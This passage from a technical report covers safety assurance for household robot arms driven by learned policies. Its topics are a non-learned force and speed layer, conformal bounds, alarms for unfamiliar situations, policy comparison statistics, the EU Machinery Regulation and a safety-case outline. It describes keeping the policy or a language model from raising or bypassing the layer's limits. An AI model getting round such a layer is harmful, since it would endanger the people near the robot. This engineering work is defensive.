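TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, so an engineer can use it to explain the design but can't yet certify a robot against it. The requirements are to come in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice for part 1, lists the same three uses and says engineers should apply the document together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April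 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

### Where the layer is not enough

The argument holds only if the layer has no learned parts, but many useful layers have them. For example, a shield that tracks people in a home would have to rely on a neural network to process camera images.

Suppose this network misses one in 1,000 people who come within reach, and someone comes within reach ten times an hour. The shield then fails about 0.01 times per hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for level d. To show that the network meets that limit, an assessor would need 30 million approaches without a miss. Adding a different kind of sensor helps only if it detects people the first one misses. A child behind a kitchen counter, for example, is hidden from both a camera and a laser scanner.

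As with a language model, the solution is to let perception tighten a limit but never loosen it. If the arm can exceed a speed that is safe for contact when the detector finds nobody, the detector is a safety function and needs the same evidence as any other. Developers will find this restrictive, since tracking people is useful mainly for letting the arm speed up when nobody is near.

For some tasks, the layer also can't guarantee the force limit without blocking the task. Suppose a massage robot needs to press on a forearm with 90 N to be effective, and the proposed limit for slow, blunt pressing is 100 N. If the robot estimates force from its motors with an error of up to 15 N, the layer has to cap the estimate at 85 N to guarantee the limit, which is too low for the massage. A better force sensor would solve this part of the problem, but the layer still couldn't distinguish pressing on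 a muscle from pressing on the bone beside it. The robot's safety therefore depends partly on the policy's skill, which only trials can measure.

Contact makes the layer's mathematics harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that the governing equations change abruptly when a robot goes from free motion to impact, or from sticking to sliding. A single guarantee often stops being valid at these transitions, so a designer may need a separate one for each kind of contact. For example, a proof that covers only steady pressing does not cover a hand slipping off a shoulder.

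Finally, a layer can only enforce the limits that someone gave it. Force and speed caps don't stop a policy from pouring hot tea on someone's lap. Hazards like this call for either physical measures, such as a lid on the cup, or evidence about the policy.

### Evidence about the learned parts

When the safety claim depends partly on the policy or the perception, several statistical methods can provide more useful evidence than a success rate, but that evidence falls far short of performance level d.

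#### Calibrated bounds

Pagliarani and colleagues propose that a robot predict a cautious bound on its safety margin before it acts. For contact force, the margin is

ρ = 1 − F / F_max,

where F is the contact force and F_max the limit. A positive margin means that the force is within the limit. The robot calculates a lower bound L for each possible action, carries out an action only if L is above zero, and otherwise switches to a defined fallback, such as stopping or asking for help. The real margin should fall below the bound in no more than a chosen fraction α of validation trials.

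Conformal prediction is a common way to get such a bound. The developer runs 99 trials that the predictor hasn't trained on and records how far the real peak force exceeded the prediction in each. For α = 5%, they take the fifth-largest of these errors and add it to every future prediction. Suppose that error is 25 N. If the robot predicts a peak of 60 N on a forearm with a limit of 100 N, the cautious estimate is 85 N, L is 0.15, and the robot may proceed. If the limit were 80 N, L would be negative and the robot would have to fall back.

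The method requires no assumptions about how the predictor works, so it is attractive for large networks. But it assumes that future situations come from the same mixture as the 99 trials, and moving the robot to a new kitchen can break that assumption without anyone noticing.

The 5% error target is also only an average over all trials. If one trial in 20 involves a child, the bound could be wrong for every child and still meet the target, so developers should check it separately for each group of people and each kind of object. A robot that picks the action with the best-looking bound will also tend to pick one whose bound is too optimistic. With 20 candidate actions, each with an independent 5% chance of a wrong bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 64%. The target has to hold for the actions that the robot selects, so the validation trials must include the selection step.

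Smaller values of α require more trials. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 when α is 1%, and about a million when α is one in a million.

#### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A policy is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, so it would help if the robot could recognise them. One approach compares the network's internal representation of the current image with those of the training images and raises an alarm if none are close. Another generates several action chunks for the same image and treats large differences between them as a warning.

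The alarm threshold is hard to set. If the robot checks every half second and the alarm goes off in 1% of ordinary checks, it will give 72 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one in an eight-hour day requires a threshold that only one ordinary check in about 58,000 exceeds, and the alarm will then miss more of the strange situations. How many it misses is hard to measure, because a developer can only test situations that somebody thought of.

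Disagreement can also miss errors, because sampled chunks can agree and still be wrong. For example, they may all continue towards the cup although a forearm is in the way. A disagreement alarm is a good reason to slow the arm or pause the task, but the absence of an alarm shouldn't allow the robot to do anything it couldn't otherwise do.

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend trials with noise, hidden objects and conditions outside the training data. They also recommend checking whether the robot stops being overcautious once the uncertainty has passed. This check is easy to forget, but if a robot stays overcautious, its owner will soon look for a way to switch the alarm off.

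#### Comparing two policies

A new policy can have fewer violations than an old one by chance, yet developers often cite such a difference as evidence that the new policy is safer. In the four-policy comparison, 10 of ACT's 50 episodes exceeded 60 N, compared with 3 of PAC-ACT's 50. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives about a 7% chance of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally likely to press too hard. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the episode counts alone don't establish that the force penalty helped. PAC-ACT also spent much less time above the limit, which makes a benefit more plausible, but about 100 episodes per policy would have been a sounder test.

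Comparing two policies takes fewer trials when both run from the same starting positions, because a hard scene then counts against both. A developer who checks the results ten times during a test, and stops as soon as the difference seems significant, will find a false improvement about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

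After an update, developers usually want to show that the new policy is no worse than the old one, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove this. If each policy has 3 violations in 50 episodes, the new one's true violation rate could still be about 9 percentage points higher. A better approach is to decide beforehand how much deterioration would be acceptable, then run enough trials to rule out anything larger.

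### What the rules require now

The rules for robots in Europe are changing at the moment, and several dates matter in December 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Recognised under the old EU Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
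| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | To apply by 2 August 2028 |

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements that standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) updated the list of harmonised standards for the old Directive, and IBF Solutions reports that it added both parts of ISO 10218:2025. The Directive ends on 20 January 2027, so anyone selling a robot after that date should check whether the standards are also listed for the new Regulation. BSI's edition of part 1 compares it only with the old Directive's requirements, which did not mention machine learning.

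The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The same applies to a learned safety function inside a machine, though the outside body then has to assess only that part. A policy that performs no safety function doesn't trigger this requirement, which gives manufacturers another reason to base the safety claim on a non-learned layer.

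The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the customer's home clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether one with fixed weights does. A manufacturer whose shield relies on a trained person detector would be wise to plan for outside assessment. Conventional devices for detecting people are in a less strict category, and their manufacturers may assess them themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

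Under other provisions, neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function if that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A language model that can raise a robot's force limit would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". This is simple for an arm that packs boxes, but a household robot that accepts any spoken request needs its task defined much more carefully.

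The home robot may not fall under the Regulation, which excludes household appliances insofar as EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. The manufacturer should clarify early whether a humanoid that does the laundry counts as a household appliance.

The EU's AI Act was originally going to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. In July 2026 a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, logging and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards for the AI Act. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one so far, on quality management.

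The European Trade Union Confederation criticises the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The article describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, and that standards can't create protections the law doesn't contain.

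They are right that manufacturers will have no equivalent duties on data quality and quality management until the new requirements apply. But the Regulation does more than they suggest, since it already includes outside assessment and some logging for self-evolving systems. The manufacturer has to keep those records only to prove conformity to a national authority, so the forklift driver and the safety representative would still have no right to see them.

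### When to assess again

Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary. These measures count only if they are guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, except private owners who modify a robot for their own use.

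This threshold is too high to serve as an engineering rule. A manufacturer that announces monthly policy updates has planned them, so an update may never count as a substantial modification, however differently the robot behaves afterwards. The need for new tests depends on which evidence the change affects:

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same layer and objects | Policy trials, and force tests of contacts taken from the policy |
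| New tool or a new kind of object | Force and pressure tests with that object, and policy trials |
| New gripper or arm | All force tests, the layer's mass settings and the policy trials |
| New person detector used by the layer | The evidence for that safety function, and possibly an outside assessment |
| New limits or new software in the layer | The layer's reliability assessment and the force tests |
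| New room or furniture | The check for places where the arm could trap someone |

Even small changes to a policy need new evidence, because nobody can predict from the size of a training update how much the behaviour will shift. A developer who adds 50 demonstrations of opening drawers may find that the robot now reaches for cups with a straighter arm, which hits harder in the direction it is extended.

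A useful set of repeat trials includes every scene in which an earlier version failed. Passing them shows the developer has fixed known faults, but it can't establish a violation rate, because the developer may have trained the new policy on those scenes. The rule of three needs scenes that nobody used for training or for choosing between versions.

### What to log afterwards

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines with a software-based safety system to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. For machinery in general, a record of interventions and of each version of the safety software must remain available for five years after the upload. The Regulation also requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of any modification.

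An investigator would need more than this after an injury. The log should contain the versions of the policy and the layer, the instruction, the targets the policy sent, the targets the layer let through, the joint angles and the motor currents. Camera images would help explain what went wrong, but recording them in a home is a serious intrusion. A robot could keep the last 30 seconds of images in memory and save them only after a suspicious contact.

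The manufacturer also needs to know how many hours robots spend within reach of people, which none of the injury records include. If 200 robots work near people for eight hours a day over 100 days and nobody reports an injury, the rule of three gives a rate below one injury per 53,000 hours. That assumes people report every injury. If they report only one in ten, the upper bound rises to one per 5,300 hours.

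The safety layer intervenes more often than people are injured, so its interventions reveal problems sooner. Suppose the layer normally limits the arm's pressing force twice in 100 hours. After an update it does so 12 times in 200 hours, when four would be normal. An excess this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the manufacturer should withdraw the update and look for the cause before anyone gets hurt. Records of these interventions would also be useful for safety research on VLAs, which Zhang and colleagues say is held back by a scarcity of data on failures and near misses during contact.

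### Outline of a safety argument

A safety argument, often called a safety case, lists the claims that together make a robot acceptable and gives the evidence for each. For the arm that hands blunt objects to a seated adult, it could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The people, objects and room are within stated bounds | Written description of use, and checks at installation | A visitor's child, or a knife on the table |
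| The list of hazards is complete enough | Risk assessment, injury records, logged runs and simulated search | Contacts nobody thought of |
| Any contact within the layer's caps stays below the body limits | 72 scripted force and pressure measurements, each at least 10% below its limit | Wrong choice of worst pose, and limits based on healthy adults |
| The layer keeps to its caps | Calculated performance level d, code review, and tests with deliberate faults such as an unplugged encoder | Causes that disable both circuits |
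| The policy can't change or bypass the layer | Separate processor, write-protected settings, and tests with absurd commands | A maintenance port left open |
| A trapped person can get free | Release tests while the arm presses on the instrument | A person who can't reach the switch |
| Drops, pinches and other harm outside the caps are rare and mild | Covers over gaps, light unbreakable objects, and at least 300 clean policy trials with many different people | The trials show a rate below 1% per handover, and no better |
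| The evidence still applies to the robot in use | Version records, repeat tests after changes, and a log of interventions per hour | Unreported injuries |
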